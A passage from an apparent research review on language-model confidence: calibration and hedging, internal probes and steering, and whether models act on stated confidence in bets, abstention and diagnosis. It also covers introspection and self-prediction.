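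Jackson and colleagues describe the test as measuring "knowledge calibration", but the rate is not a calibration score because its formula leaves out stated confidence. A wrong answer counts the same whether the model attached 30% or 99% confidence to it. The formula also leaves out right answers. Suppose one model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 9. Its rate is 12/21, or 57%, but 87% of the answers it gives are right. Another model answers 20 correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 72. Its rate is 8/80, or 10%, but only 71% of the answers it gives are right. A user who receives an answer therefore has more reason to trust the model with the higher rate.

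Claude Fable 5.2 is close to the first of these models, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 on the test. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, about 12% of its answers were wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 8%.

A high rate is still a problem for anyone who takes an unhedged answer as a sign that the model knows. But whether a model should guess depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as on the model's credence, so a high rate alone doesn't show that its credences are too high.

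### Comparing wording with repeated answers

To measure faithfulness, researchers need to score both what a model says and how uncertain it is. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, describe the usual method for measuring uncertainty. They sample further answers to the same question, and a language model judges whether each one contradicts a given sentence of the original answer. The model's internal confidence in the sentence, C, is the share of answers that do not contradict it. A separate score, D, measures how decisive the sentence sounds to human readers. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the method to each step of a model's reasoning, with the formula

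F = 1 − |D − C|

Suppose a model writes "Fincher directed it", with a decisiveness of 1, and 6 of 20 further answers name someone else. C and F are then both 0.7. If the model had written "It was probably Fincher", and readers rated its decisiveness at 0.7, F would be 1.

A simple average of F would be misleadingly high for a model that always sounds certain and whose answers usually agree. Researchers therefore group the sentences by C, average F within each group, and weight the groups equally. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5.

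Yona and colleagues report scores between 0.5 and 0.7 for how well models' decisiveness matches their internal confidence, where 0.5 means no relation. In *MetaFaith* (2025), models without special instructions scored close to 0.5 or below. Prompts that told them to express uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2, but no single wording worked best for every model.

Even a score of 0.7 may not show much of a relation between decisiveness and internal confidence. If every sentence had a decisiveness of 0.5, the gap between D and C would average 0.25 across the groups, and the model would score 0.75 even though its decisiveness didn't vary with its confidence. Part of the gain from prompting could therefore come from more hedging overall, not from better-placed hedges. *MetaFaith* also reports the correlation between the two measures, which is better evidence of a relation, and it remained weak.

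These scores have the same problems as using repeated answers to measure a credence. Yona and colleagues interpret the standard more modestly, taking "I am confident" to indicate that the model would probably give the same answer again. A user can check that without deciding whether models have credences. Some researchers use "faithfulness" differently. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), for example, it depends on whether the answer was correct.

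### What a model's hedging words mean

The decisiveness score assumes that a model uses "perhaps" and "probably" as people do. Liu and Cohan tested a weaker requirement, that a model uses each expression consistently in its own way. For example, a model might write "perhaps" whenever nearly all its answers agree, and readers who learned this could interpret the word correctly.

For 13 models and 11 question sets, they calculated the average internal confidence of the sentences in which each expression appeared. If "I think" appears in sentences with confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, its value for that model and question set is 0.7. They then used these values to predict each model's internal confidence in new sentences.

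The predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average for new questions from the same set, but by 0.12 to 0.29 for questions from other sets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Different expressions also tended to have similar values within a set, even though the models' internal confidence usually ranged from 0 to 1. A reader could therefore learn little from whether a model wrote "probably" or "I think".

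The order of the expressions seemed more stable. In most models, expressions with higher values on one set of questions also had higher values on others, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as an expression. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it did not fall for Qwen3-1.7B. So for many models, whether an answer is hedged is more informative than which hedge it uses.

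For most models, the values were higher on question sets where the model was more accurate. "Probably" may go with less agreement on hard questions than on easy ones. This is not necessarily a defect unique to models, since people's use of such words also depends on context. But a reader who has learned what level of agreement a word goes with in one subject cannot assume the same level in another.

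### Internal directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Probes can help show why stated confidence is inaccurate. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They asked each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from the model's activations before it began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the model's accuracy on groups of questions, although the prompt did not mention confidence. Another probe, trained on prompts that asked only for a confidence rating, predicted the number the model would state.

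The two probes found almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its likely accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

The angle is weaker evidence than it looks, given Ying and colleagues' warning about ordinary angles between directions. Miao and Ungar also trained the probes on different prompts, and changing the prompt alone made Poulis and colleagues' truth directions almost perpendicular. When Miao and Ungar compared sets of ten directions, the sets were almost as far apart as random ones, but this comparison also relies on ordinary angles.

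When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were partly opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the similarity reached +0.26. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect". However, their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything. The result therefore shows that a request to solve a problem changes the model's internal state, but it does not show that reasoning does.

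Their steering experiments are more convincing. Adding the confidence direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. Using the accuracy probe to choose how far to steer on each question reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

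The steered numbers are better calibrated, but they may not be more faithful. The researchers trained the probe on answers marked for correctness, so the steering makes the model state their estimate of its accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong answer 50 times, a calibrated number would be low, while a faithful one would be high because the model answers so consistently.

Miao and Ungar think the problem is that models fail to express information they have, while Yona and colleagues think the information is often missing. Both could be partly right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a test of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, in which stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance, and the best probe of the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.837. The activations contained much more information than the stated confidence, but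 still not enough to identify most errors without also rejecting many right answers.

### "Might", "I don't know" and a number

The way a model expresses uncertainty also affects how overconfident it seems. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B on 450 short stories. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one. Two possible worlds remain, so an agent can say only that the pencil *might* be in the blue box. Other stories also rule out the red box, so the pencil must be in the blue one.

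The researchers asked the model for a sentence, for an answer with the option "I don't know", or for a rating from 1 to 5. When the story settled the question, the model consistently expressed certainty. When the story left the question open, the model still expressed certainty in 14% of its sentences, 27% of its answers when it could say "I don't know", and 80% of its ratings.

The figure for ratings may overstate the problem. The prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes-or-no question without first asking for the answer. A model might choose 5 because it was certain the story did not settle the question. The other two figures do not have this ambiguity.

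The researchers then looked for features, or patterns of internal activity, that made the model express uncertainty. When they suppressed the 20 strongest, the share of correctly hedged sentences fell from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features had no effect on correct expressions of certainty. They conclude that this model expresses certainty unless a small set of features overrides that default.

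Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of the 34 overconfident sentences and 30 of the 82 cases where the model should have said "I don't know", but only 1 of the 241 overconfident ratings. The same internal mechanism seems to influence both "might" and "I don't know", but it has little effect on the rating. The study did not test larger models or models that reason before answering. If the result holds for them, a hedge would be better evidence of internal uncertainty than a low confidence rating.

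### Whether training can close the gap

Training can make stated confidence better calibrated. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Llama-3-8B's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 52 percentage points before training and by less than 5 afterward. The study found that training mainly moved low ratings to wrong answers, although lowering every rating equally could also have narrowed the gap this much.

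Cacioli shows how such training can go wrong. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and trained Gemma to state a confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. His preregistered plan used only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When he included every question, it rose to 0.774. When he randomly reassigned the same targets across questions, AUROC stayed at chance, so the gain did not come from learning a format.

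The improved model almost always gave its confidence as either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it gave 5% and 77% of the time when it gave 95%, so its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was still about 18 points too extreme at each end. Its accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Cacioli treats this second experiment as exploratory, and it needs replication.

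Other researchers train models with a penalty based on the Brier score, which seems to reward sincerity as well. If an agent has a credence c in its answer and states r, the penalty it expects is

c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r² = (r − c)² + c(1 − c),

which is smallest when r = c. An agent that knows its credence and wants to minimise the penalty should therefore state it. But training reduces the actual penalty on questions with known answers, not the penalty the agent expects. It could do this by making the model's credences more accurate, or by teaching it to state numbers that predict its errors while its credences stay the same.

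Researchers could find out which happens by looking at questions where a model gives the same wrong answer every time. If training lowers the stated confidence but repeated answers and a well-tested belief probe still indicate high confidence, the model's statements have become better calibrated and less faithful. Researchers who want faithfulness would have to train the stated confidence to match how often the model's answers agree, which needs no answer key. A model trained this way would state near certainty that Coppola directed *Fight Club* if it always named her. This would help someone studying what the model believes, but it would mislead a user who just wanted to know who directed the film.

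## Whether models act on the confidence they state

A model can state well-calibrated confidence and still not act on it. The program that attached "75%" to every answer was calibrated regardless of how it acted afterward. To test whether stated confidence guides a model's actions, researchers measure the confidence, offer the model a choice, and compare the choice with what that confidence would justify.

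### What a credence implies for a bet

Suppose an agent with $100 has a credence of 0.8 that the tests passed. A market sells tickets for $0.60 that pay $1 if the tests passed, and tickets for $0.40 that pay $1 if they failed. Given the agent's credence, each dollar spent on "passed" tickets returns 0.8/0.6, or about $1.33, on average. An agent that values every additional dollar equally (linear utility) should therefore spend all $100 on "passed" tickets. It will have $166.67 if the tests passed and nothing if they failed.

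An agent with logarithmic utility cares about proportional gains and losses, so it never risks everything. If it spends a share f of its capital on "passed", its expected utility, apart from a constant, is

0.8 ln(1 + 2f/3) + 0.2 ln(1 − f),

which is greatest at f = 1/2. It spends $50 and ends up with either $133.33 or $50. For a credence c above the price m, the best share is (c − m)/(1 − m), a rule called the Kelly criterion.

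The two agents stake different amounts, but both bet on "passed" because their credence is above the price. The price may also change their credence, since other traders may know something they don't. If their credence fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the second agent would stake only $25, but still on "passed". The side an agent chooses is therefore a fairer test than the amount it stakes.

### Bets, searches and challenges

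In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) used bets like these in the first of three experiments on seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. They began with a fair coin, with heads priced at 0.25 or 0.75. Six of the models chose the right side every time under both kinds of utility, while Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side in two of the four cases. GPT-4o and the two Gemini models also staked exactly the right amount, even though one of the two worked examples in the logarithmic prompt wrongly gave a stake of $13.30 instead of the $40 given by the Kelly criterion.

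The researchers then used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence by asking for a probability or by reading it from the probabilities of the tokens "T" and "F". In a separate conversation, they gave the model the market price and asked it to bet. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its measured confidence implied, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet against that side in most cases. The bets were far from random, though, since the sides each model chose under linear and logarithmic utility had a correlation of around 0.9.

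So most of the models understood the task and had a stable tendency to bet one way or the other. But their bets may have followed a credence that the researchers did not measure. The betting prompt asked the model to form its own estimate first and allowed it to reason, whereas the token probabilities came from a one-letter answer. A model could lean towards "F" in its one-letter answer, reach an estimate of 0.7 after reasoning, and bet on the basis of that estimate. Comparing each bet with the estimate made in the same conversation would show whether the model had bet badly or changed its estimate. The published betting prompt also contains a worked example that ends in a bet on "yes", which may have led some models to bet that way.

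In the second experiment, models answered 400 trivia questions. They then saw the same questions with a search tool that would give reliably correct answers, to be used only if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and checked whether models searched less often in the more confident groups. This method doesn't assume a particular confidence level at which a model should search. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the rate of searching never rose with confidence. Most correlations were positive but well below 1, and they were close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities. Noise may explain some of the low correlations. If a model is nearly always 95% to 100% confident, the ten groups hardly differ in confidence, and their order is largely due to chance.

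The third experiment measured how often a model kept its answer when a user said it was wrong. A consistent model should change its answer more readily when it is less confident. With confidence measured by token probabilities, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88 for consistency over four sets of questions, GPT-4o 0.84, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.44. Measuring confidence differently could reverse the result. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored +0.64 when the researchers used repeated answers and −0.89 when they used token probabilities.

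Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. Across the three experiments, consistency had an average correlation of 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with task accuracy. With so few models, the correlations with calibration ranged from −0.46 to 0.69, so the average shows only that no strong relation was visible. We should not expect a strong one, because calibration measures how well confidence matches the facts, while consistency measures how well it matches behaviour.

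Pal and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap and think both contribute. Their methods may not measure the confidence that guides a model's actions, or the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. One of their smaller tests suggests that the conversation also affects the gap. When the open models had to end their first answer with a percentage, their responses to challenges matched their confidence more closely, by 0.19 on the scale from −1 to 1. The improvement appeared only when the researchers measured confidence by repeated answers.

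### Whether any rational agent would choose in this way

We can use bets to test an agent's credences only if we know what the agent wants. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this requirement by looking for patterns of choice that no rational agent could show, whatever its goals, if its stated probabilities were its credences. They described patients to a model and asked for the probability of a disease in one conversation. In another, they asked the model to decide whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer.

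Let p be the probability of disease, and let u(yes, ill) be the utility of diagnosing a patient who is ill, and so on. The expected advantage of "yes" over "no" is

p [u(yes, ill) − u(no, ill)] + (1 − p) [u(yes, well) − u(no, well)].

This is linear in p, so as the stated probability rises, the model should choose "yes" over "no" more often, or less often if its preferences are perverse. The trend should not change direction.

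The other main test is whether the stated probability reflects everything the model knows about the patient's condition. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill, and 30 of them are. If it diagnoses 20 of the 100 as ill using only that number and chance, about 6 of the 20 should be ill. If 15 are, its decisions must use information that the stated 30% leaves out.

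The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the choice between "yes" and "no" never significantly reversed direction. Reversals were more common when one of the options was to defer, but GPT-5 with high reasoning had none. Every combination failed the second test, though often narrowly. Knowing whether the patient was actually ill improved predictions of the model's decision by 0% to 23%.

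A model can fail the second test even if it acts on a genuine credence. If it has credences of 0.28 and 0.33 in two cases and reports both as 30%, its decisions will reflect a difference that is missing from its reports. The failures show that the stated number is not exactly the model's credence, but it could still be a rounded or noisy version of it. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities can be a useful guide to behaviour if researchers check them for each model and task. They also found that models whose decisions fitted their probabilities better did not reliably have more coherent probabilities, so a Dutch book test cannot replace a test of actions.

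### Confidence and abstention in four phases

Declining to answer is an action too, and here the evidence that models use their confidence is more favourable. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen 80B in four phases:

1. A model answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. The researchers took the token probability of the option it chose, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions, and separately asked it to rate its confidence in words.
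2. The model saw the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers steered the activations of Gemma towards higher or lower confidence.
4. They told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. The researchers described its decisions with the formula

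probability of abstaining = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty),

where confidence comes from the first phase and difficulty is based on how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 other runs. Raising confidence by 10 points lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. The effect of confidence was about ten times that of difficulty, the ease of finding relevant Wikipedia articles, or the wording of the question. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

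GPT-4o followed this rule only loosely. On the fitted curve, it would abstain about 27% of the time at a confidence of 97% and answer about 27% of the time at 57%. Confidence predicted GPT-4o's choices better than the other predictors tested, but it left most of the variation in them unexplained.

In the third phase, the researchers compared Gemma's activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining with those on 25 questions where it preferred answering only slightly. They used the difference as a steering direction. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of new questions. It abstained on 66.5% when steered most strongly toward low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly toward high confidence.

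The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each intermediate quantity. Steering moved probability from the abstention option to the answers, and this shift accounted for 67.1% of steering's effect on abstaining. A change in how Gemma turned a given level of confidence into a decision accounted for 26.2%. They conclude that steering worked mainly by changing confidence.

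The steering experiment shows that an internal state affects whether Gemma abstains, but the mediation analysis adds little. Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option 5 was more probable than every answer. A shift in probability from option 5 to the answers is therefore almost the same as abstaining less. The steering direction came from comparing strong and weak preferences for answering over abstaining, so it may represent willingness to answer as much as confidence that the answer is right.

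In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. The instruction told it to answer whenever its confidence was above the threshold. GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of about 1.80c − 97.6, where c is its confidence in percent. At a confidence of 80%, this threshold is only 46%, when it should have been 80%. Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose the one that worked best.

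Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. But it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Does stated confidence track correctness or commitment?

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) proposes the explanation that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer, and is only partly an estimate of whether the answer is right.

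He asked eight models, four of which reasoned at length, to answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again, but not its rating, and decided whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". He then used AUROC to compare how well each measure of confidence predicted this decision with how well it predicted correctness. Stated confidence predicted the decision better, by 0.16 on average, while token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

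An agent's confidence can predict its decisions better than it predicts whether its answers are correct, even if that confidence is only about the truth. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent is 90% sure of half its answers and 60% sure of the rest, and commits to an answer whenever it is more than 75% sure. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but has an AUROC of only 0.70 for correctness, because some of its confident answers are wrong and many of its doubtful ones are right. The gap is 0.30 even though the agent is fully rational.

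Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlaps with token probabilities, which he treats as a measure of the evidence for the answer. In the four models that did not reason, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was correct (median 0.49). He concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component related to commitment.

Mistaken credences could produce the same result. Suppose a model's credence is based partly on evidence and partly on an error unrelated to whether the answer is right, such as a name that seems familiar for the wrong reason. The error raises both the confidence the model states and its willingness to commit. After we remove the evidence, the error still predicts the decision but not whether the answer is right. People who act on confident mistakes would show this pattern too. Kumaran accepts that a confidence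 signal can be a poor guide to the truth and still be confidence, so his results do not settle whether the extra component is readiness to commit or mistaken belief.

He also examined the activations of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered and before it had seen the option to withdraw the answer. A probe for the later decision had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for a probe for correctness. This difference is not very surprising, because the decision depends on the model's own computations, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. The distribution of activations along the decision direction is more informative. They formed two separate clusters, and the smaller contained 15.7% of the cases, close to the 15.3% in which the model withdrew its answer. The model's internal assessment of its answer therefore seems to have been close to yes-or-no, even though it reported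 a graded confidence.

Researchers could raise the penalty for a mistake to test whether a model's stated confidence reflects a credence or a readiness to commit, just as they could to separate belief from acceptance. The stated number should fall only if it reflects readiness to commit. The test requires a model whose decisions respond to the penalty, and some models' decisions do not.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

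Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, while a right answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned nothing. If the penalty is λ, an agent should answer only when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The ten models they tested on very hard questions, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence stayed the same. A credence should not depend on the penalty, but because the models' decisions hardly changed either, we can't tell whether the stated number reflected a credence or a readiness to commit.

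Wang and colleagues show that the models would have lost far fewer points if a program had applied the rule to their stated confidence. On a scale that divides out the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's average score at high penalties would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09. The researchers infer that the stated confidence was useful and the models failed to use it. But never answering would have scored 0, better than the rule achieved for any of the ten models, so most of the gain could have come just from answering less often.

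| Study | Action | What counts as consistent | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Betting on forecasts | Choosing the side that confidence favours at the market price | At most 79% of bets |
| Yamin and colleagues | Diagnosing patients | A steady trend as the stated probability rises | Almost always, for "yes" or "no" |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Abstaining | Abstaining less at higher confidence | In all four models, but loosely |
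| Wang and colleagues | Abstaining when mistakes are costly | Applying the threshold that the penalty implies | Rarely at high penalties |

Part of the disagreement comes from these different standards. Suppose a model states 90% when it acts as if its credence were 0.6, and 70% when it acts as if it were 0.4. It acts more confident when it states higher confidence, so it could pass the tests in the second and third rows. But at a market price of 0.65, it would bet against the outcome in both cases, even though both stated probabilities are above the price. A model's confidence can therefore influence what it does even if the model often acts against the number it states.

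Whether a model acts on its stated confidence also depends on the kind of action. GPT-4o usually bet against its forecasts, but its confidence predicted fairly well when it would abstain or give in to a user. To abstain, it only has to compare its confidence with some level, while betting also requires it to compare two numbers and choose a side. GPT-4o did this perfectly when the credence was obviously one half, so it seems to have trouble carrying a forecast from one conversation into another, not with the arithmetic of betting. Similarly, Kumaran and colleagues gave models a threshold as a percentage in the fourth phase of their study, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to work it out from a penalty.

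Models also have habits that override confidence. In *Nudgeability* (2026), open-weight models could pass a question to a free helper that was guaranteed to be right, but still answered 19% to 96% of the questions themselves, depending on the model and question type. Measuring confidence can disturb these habits. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that asking a model whether it needed a tool substantially changed whether it used one. A confidence rating may therefore be a poor guide to what the model does when it isn't asked for one.

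Models' actions can diverge from their internal representations as well as from their stated confidence. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the small model gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid to a goal. They used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being, inferred from its moves how much it valued each position, and calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given that representation. The average loss fell from 0.467 when the model moved at once to 0.268 when it reasoned first. The probes' estimate of its position became less certain with reasoning, so better knowledge of its position does not explain the improvement. In three cases, the model walked into a wall but correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

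The figures for lost value are rough, since the inferred values predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The collisions are easier to interpret, because an agent that wants to reach the goal and believes a wall is in the way has no reason to walk into it. Either the report did not express the belief that guided the move, or no belief guided it.

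### What readiness to commit would mean for belief

If Kumaran is right, "I am 90% sure" is better evidence that a model will stand by its answer than that the answer is correct. Dispositionalists could welcome this, because they count being prepared to stand by p as part of believing p. On a threshold view, the nearly yes-or-no verdict inside Gemma 4 looks more like a plain belief than a credence, and the stated number would then be better evidence that the model believes its answer than of how strongly it believes it. But the study tested only one disposition, showing an answer to a user. A believer should also use the answer in its plans, bet on it and draw conclusions from it, and the results on betting suggest that these dispositions do not always go together.

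Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs among internal representations. The state that Kumaran found does well on one of their criteria, because the model seems to use it, but badly on another, because it carries little information about whether the answer is true. Kumaran isolated the part of the stated-confidence direction that was unrelated to token probabilities, and steering Gemma 4 along it towards low confidence made the model abstain more. Since the state is so weakly related to truth, it fits acceptance, which means treating the answer as settled for present purposes, at least as well as it fits belief. The state behind the token probabilities is a better candidate for a credence, at least in models that do not reason, where those probabilities track correctness better.

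*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) suggests that researchers can measure a model's reported belief that an answer is true separately from its commitment, meaning how strongly it stands behind the answer and would defend it if challenged. Training a model on preferred responses raised its reported commitment but barely changed its reported belief. If one report can change without the other, at least some questions about confidence measure more than readiness to commit, and a question's wording may determine whether the stated number reflects belief or commitment.

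A designer who ascribes credences from outside can avoid the dispute. The designer can use past cases to calculate how often the answer was right when the agent stated 90%, and how often the agent acted on that answer. These two probabilities are useful for different purposes.

The sceptical view that a model merely plays a character could also explain the link between ratings and decisions, because a character who says "I'm certain" should stand by the answer later. But the models that did not reason could not have matched their decisions to their ratings by rereading them, because Kumaran did not show them the ratings. Something in the network must have led to both the rating and the decision, whether we call it the model's state or part of the machinery for playing the character.

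### Newer models

Most of these results come from models that have since been replaced. Pal and colleagues tested nothing newer than Gemini 2.5, and the main results on abstention come from GPT-4o. The evidence from more recent models is more encouraging. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) infers a model's probability from the point at which it stops acting as the required probability rises, then compares this with the probability the model states. The two were closer in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, all using extended reasoning, than in Llama 4 or in Qwen 3.6 without reasoning. GPT-5.5 did worse without reasoning. The comparison excludes the least consistent behaviour, where a model's choices switched back and forth.

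Smolin and Wilder went further by presenting the same decision in three ways: as a required probability of 33%, as one kind of mistake being twice as bad as the other, and as a bet at 2:1 odds. For the most capable models, a rule fitted to two of these versions accurately predicted choices in the third, and even in a different subject area. These models' choices nearly matched a policy of acting whenever an inferred degree of belief passed a threshold, and the probabilities they stated were relatively good measures of that belief. Pal and colleagues found the opposite, but in a different kind of experiment, where models bet against a market on real forecasts instead of judging patients, players and experiments.

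The proposal about readiness to commit also needs replication, especially in reasoning models, for which Kumaran had no equally good measure of the evidence for an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) builds on his study but tracks a fixed probe's reading through a conversation instead of the model's stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, that reading changed along with the answer the model kept after the user's next message.

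## Whether a stated confidence is a report of an internal state

"I am 90% sure that the tests passed" is a statement about the agent as well as the tests. KD45, the standard logic of belief, includes the introspection axioms, so its agents are always right about what they do and do not believe.

An agent can meet part of this standard without examining itself. If asked whether it believes the tests passed, it can consider whether they passed and say "yes" if it concludes they did. This is harder when the agent has no view, because it must notice that it reached no conclusion. It could also produce a confidence figure by considering how likely it is that the tests passed. But that figure might be a new judgement made to answer the question, not a report of the credence that guided its earlier actions.

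### Three definitions of introspection

Researchers call an agent's access to its own states introspection, but they disagree about what it requires. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

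Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini models to write about elephants and then describe themselves. One model wrote a poem, and its output claimed that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They attribute this claim to imitation of human writers. Another model wrote a sentence and then classified its own sampling temperature as high or low. The network has no direct access to this setting. At a low temperature, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, described the sentence as plain and factual, and correctly answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and correctly answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the answer through the sentence.

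*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) replies with a case in which someone takes a sleeping man's temperature. If he wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly says that he has a fever, he has not introspected, because anyone could have read it, just as another model can read the elephant sentence. The paper's definition requires introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

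Song and colleagues also tested how well four GPT and Gemini models judge their own temperature setting. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and no better on their own sentences than on those of other models. About half of the reports were therefore wrong and fail even the lightweight definition, which requires accuracy, so the two definitions differ only on the correct reports.

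*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for counting a model's description of its internal state as introspective. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state were different. The state must influence the description internally, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must have a metacognitive representation, meaning a representation of the state itself. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because that word is now the most likely one. This answer would fail the fourth criterion, because the model would have named its state without representing it.

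| Definition | Requirement | Is a correct reading of temperature from one's own sentence introspection? |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | An accurate report that the state helped to cause | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | Better access than an outsider has at the same cost | No, because another model can read the sentence |
| Lindsey | Accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation | No, because the influence passes through the sentence |

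The metacognitive criterion is the closest to the logic, in which B_a B_a p is a belief about a belief. Privileged access matters most to someone who wants to know whether asking a model can tell them anything that asking another model could not.

### Predicting their own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for privileged access by having models predict their own behaviour. One question asked a model for the second character of the response it would give if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first.

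On new kinds of task, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%), so general ability does not explain the advantage in self-prediction. After training on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4% against 21.7%), although this training included no predictions.

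Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the second character. This would explain why the models could not predict longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. It would also give a model access that outsiders lack, without requiring it to represent its own states. The advantage disappeared when the task was to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a challenge. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, was right 76.5% of the time.

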